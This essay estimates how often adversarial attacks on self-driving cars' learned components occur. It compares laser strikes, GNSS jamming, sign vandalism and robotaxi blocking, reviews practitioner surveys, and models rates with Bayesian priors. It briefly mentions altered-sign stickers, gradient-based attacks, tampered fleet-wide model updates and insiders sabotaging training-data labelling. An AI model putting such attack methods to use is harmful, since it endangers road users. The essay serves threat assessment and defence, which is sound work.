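Reports of jamming rose by 67% compared with 2023 and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, while the rate of signal losses in flight data rose by 43% between 2023 and 2025. Better reporting may explain part of the gap, although the three figures measure different things.

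Much of this interference happens near conflict zones, where armed forces jam signals to stop drones and missiles. They have expensive equipment and no reason to fear arrest, and they usually aren't targeting the airliners. By the definition used for cars, most of these events wouldn't be attacks, for the same reason that the van driver's jamming wasn't. These events show that interference can become very common when somebody powerful has another use for it, but they are poor evidence of how many people want to mislead a car's sign recogniser.

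### Road signs, stolen cars and blocked robotaxis

Defacing road signs is the closest match in method, but nobody seems to keep a national count. Road crews can replace a damaged sign without recording whether a vandal, a lorry or the weather damaged it. A council could get a useful local figure by recording the cause of every replacement for a year, but the vandalism it recorded would mostly be theft for souvenirs and graffiti rather than attempts to mislead vehicles.

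Electronic car theft shows that criminals will adopt a technical method if it pays. Thieves use devices that relay or imitate the signal of a car key. In February 2025 the British government said that about 40% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales involve such devices. Police there record well over 100,000 stolen vehicles a year, which suggests at least 40,000 electronic thefts, or about one for every 900 vehicles on the road. The total number of thefts is reliable because owners notice when a car is gone and have to tell the police to claim on their insurance, but the method is often a guess. Criminals usually have much less money to gain from making a car misread a sign than from stealing it.

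People who block robotaxis target the same vehicles as people who want to mislead the software, often with similar motives, such as amusement or hostility to AI. There seems to be no official count of blocking cases. Waymo called them exceedingly rare when it was making 100,000 trips a week, but even one case in 100,000 trips would have meant about one a week. Operators could count them from camera footage. These cases may be a poor guide to the frequency of attacks on the software, however, because anyone who can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it has little need to fool its software.

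| Class | Usual motive | Skill and cost | Risk of arrest | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers at aircraft | Amusement | No skill, cheap | Very low | Good, through pilots |
| Satellite-navigation interference | Military, or avoiding tracking | Varies widely | Very low for states | Good where flight data exists |
| Defaced or stolen signs | Amusement, souvenirs | No skill, cheap | Low | Poor |
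| Electronic car theft | Money | Some skill, special device | Fairly low | Good for the theft, weaker for the method |
| Blocked robotaxis | Amusement, hostility | No skill, free | Higher, because the cars film | Good inside the company only |
| Attacks on learned components | Mostly unknown | Low for a crude picture, high for a tested pattern | Probably low for a sign | Probably poor |

### What practitioners report

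Surveys of people who build machine-learning systems come closer to the question, although few of those systems drive a car. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had already experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, said yes. The researchers then asked what had happened:

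| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as a botnet | 4 |
| Too little to tell | 9 |

Only 3.6% of the sample had therefore described an attack on machine learning. Two of these five cases concerned image-recognition errors that led to dangerous path planning in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anybody had caused the errors on purpose. Without those two cases the share falls to 2.2%. If they are kept and all nine unclear replies also described attacks, it would rise to about 10%. What counts as an attack is as uncertain here as it was for the defaced stop signs.

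The question also didn't specify a time period, so the answers give the share of respondents who had ever experienced an attack, not a yearly rate. Respondents could report only attacks they had noticed. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and up to a quarter of the sample may have been academics without industry experience, whose answers could lower the share. Any respondents who mistook ordinary errors for attacks would raise it.

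A year later the same group surveyed 271 practitioners, 9.2% of them at carmakers or their suppliers. They repeated the question about circumventions, but *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) doesn't give the share who said yes. They also asked how likely people were to notice an attack on their systems, which is one of the missing factors in *q*. On a scale from 1 to 100, the answers centred on 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. The researchers concluded that these answers contained too little information to use.

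The later survey helps explain why attacks might be rare in other industries, as 48.1% of respondents said outsiders couldn't submit anything to their model. Cars are more exposed because anyone can put an object in front of a car's camera. However, trying out an attack on a car is slower. Many published methods need at least 100 attempts against the target model, and 100 passes would take about five hours at the pace of the tests on the car-park roof.

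Seals (2024) reports in *One Third of U.S. Companies Polled Experienced an AI Security Incident* that a third of US companies in a poll for the security firm HackerOne had experienced an AI security incident within a year, about nine times the 3.6% from the 2022 survey. HackerOne sells protection against such incidents, and "AI security incident" can cover much more than an attack on a model.

The most recent survey, reported in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is too small to give a rate. It questioned 12 professionals, recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. Even if none of the 12 had ever experienced an attack, the true share of professionals who had could be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Respondents with a background in security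 worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning alone made no clear difference. If worried people are also more willing to answer surveys about attacks, the results will overstate how common attacks are.

Some companies also refuse to take part in such research. Two multinationals approached for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) refused after internal risk assessments. The researchers instead interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines published reports with newly collected cases, for a total of 32 AI security incidents from all industries. It adds that published cases leave out too much about the company and the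 system for anyone to study the attackers' motives properly.

### The argument from motive

Attacks are likely to be few, mainly because misleading a model is a poor way to achieve almost any goal. Someone who wants to cause a crash doesn't need to know how a neural network works. In 1996 three teenagers died at a junction near Tampa, Florida, where a stop sign was down. A jury convicted three people who had been stealing road signs, but an appeals court later overturned the convictions. A missing sign can mislead human drivers too, whereas the best stickers on the car-park roof hid a sign from one car in four.

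Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made a similar point about machine learning in general in a 2022 position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Many academic attacks begin by computing a gradient, which means calculating which small changes to an input would mislead a model most. Real attackers mostly use simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo on a phishing page. In a 2023 paper, Grosse and colleagues add an economic reason, which is that attackers act only when the benefits outweigh the costs.

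This is a good argument against expecting many optimised stickers, but a weaker one against expecting crude attacks. The definition of an attack doesn't require any mathematics, so it can cover the use of an ordinary picture, like the one on the man's stop-sign T-shirt.

Attackers also don't need a sensible reason. American pilots report about 11,000 laser strikes a year, although the offence can bring five years in prison and seldom seems to benefit anyone. An analyst who weighed only the penalty against the gain would have predicted almost none. Pranks are therefore probably the most likely motive for attacks on cars, but pranksters often want an audience, so their attacks are more likely to become public.

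Attackers with something to lose may prefer a method that looks like an ordinary error. Suppose an attacker gains *B* from success, succeeds with probability *p*, gets caught with probability *a* and then loses *S*. Ignoring the cost of preparation, the average payoff is

- *pB* − *aS*

Calo and colleagues give the example of a founder who wants to disrupt a competitor's cars. To use invented numbers, suppose success is worth $1 million to him. Crude sabotage works half the time and carries a 20% risk of arrest, while an altered sign works 7% of the time and carries a 1% risk. Crude sabotage has the higher expected payoff if arrest would cost him less than about $2.3 million, the sign does if it would cost between $2.3 million and $7 million, and above that neither is worth the risk. With these numbers, deniability matters only to attackers in that fairly narrow middle range.

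A larger gain would widen that band, and tampering with a model update could affect a whole fleet at once. An insider might be able to do this fairly easily. In the 2022 survey, one respondent reported that a partner company's employees, who felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

Fraud is another possible motive. For example, someone could provoke a robotaxi into braking and then claim compensation for a fall. A driver who misleads his own car to support an insurance claim also commits fraud, but this is not an attack in the sense used here, because the owner has consented.

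States have the skills to attack these components and little fear of arrest. They also have a reason to keep a method secret until a crisis, since using it early would give manufacturers time to respond. A long period without attacks is therefore much weaker evidence that states won't attack than that pranksters won't. Peacetime crime is also a poor basis for estimating how often states will attack.

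### Two priors after the same silence

The estimate for the United States depends heavily on the choice of class. The laser class, applied unchanged, gives 11,000 attacks a year. The 2022 survey gives a much lower estimate. If its rate of 3.6% held for the 106 companies covered by NHTSA's crash-reporting order, about four of them would have experienced an attack on a model. Assuming one attack each over four years of using such models, that is about one attack a year.

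Both conversions are crude, because the survey counted people in many industries rather than companies that work on cars, and because nobody has shown that sign recognisers attract as many pranksters as aircraft do.

Now suppose that both analysts learn of eight years without a recorded attack by anyone who didn't want an audience. Each starts with a Gamma prior with *a* = 1, which is very spread out, and updates it as before. The last column is for someone who at first thought both priors equally plausible:

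| Recording probability *q* | Starting from lasers | Starting from the survey | Equal belief in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the record | 11,000 a year | 1 a year | 5,500 a year |
| 0.0001 | 1,120 | 1.0 | 105 |
| 0.001 | 124 | 0.99 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With *q* at 0.001, the two estimates still differ by a factor of about 125. The absence of records has greatly reduced the higher estimate but barely changed the lower one, because it can only reduce estimates high enough to imply a noticeable number of records. Here, that means rates well above 1/(*qT*), or 125 a year.

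The estimate of 124 also depends little on the laser data. If the analyst had started from 110 attacks a year, on the grounds that misleading a car is 100 times less tempting, the result would be 59, so a hundredfold change in the prior mean only halves the estimate. The analyst's certainty matters more. A narrower prior with the same mean of 11,000 (*a* = 4) gives about 480.

The last column falls faster because the empty record is also evidence about which class fits better. At *q* = 0.001, an empty record is very unlikely under the prior centred on 11,000 attacks a year, so that prior's share of belief drops from 50% to about 1%. At *q* = 0.0001 it keeps about 9%, which is enough to raise the average to 105. Someone who gives weight to both classes still can't give a useful figure without knowing *q*.

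### When to report a range

A single figure is reasonable when different classes give nearly the same result, as they do for *q* = 0.1. Otherwise a range is less misleading, with the class and *q* stated beside each end. For *q* = 0.001, the range might be "about 1 a year if attacks on cars resemble those in the 2022 survey, and about 120 if they resemble laser strikes". Neither class supports the midpoint of 60.

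Readers also need to know which attacks the rate includes. A single range for all attacks would combine attacks using T-shirts with attacks using tampered updates, which differ in who carries them out and how many people they could hurt.

### A low rate and a large campaign

Laser strikes on aircraft show that a common offence can do fairly little damage. Pilots reported about 89,000 strikes from 2016 to 2025, and the FAA has recorded 337 injuries since 2010, so there were fewer than four injuries per 1,000 strikes. According to the GAO, no known accident had been attributed to a laser as of 2022. The FAA still treats every strike as an in-flight emergency because of what could happen during a landing.

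Attacks on cars could show the opposite pattern. Suppose there are ten effective attacks a year using altered signs and one in 100 injures somebody, which averages one injury every ten years. Suppose also that once in 100 years someone tampers with a model update and 1,000 people are hurt before the manufacturer withdraws it. This averages ten injuries a year, 100 times as many, from an event 1,000 times rarer.

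The public record provides almost no evidence of how often the rarer event occurs. Even if every such campaign became public, there would be a 92% chance of seeing none in eight years. If none were seen, the 95% upper limit would be about one campaign every 2.7 years, or an average of 375 injuries a year. Better recording can't lower that limit, and more years without a campaign would lower it only slowly. A manufacturer can do more to reduce the harm from each campaign, for instance by sending each update to a small part of the fleet first and checking how those cars behave before the rest receive it.
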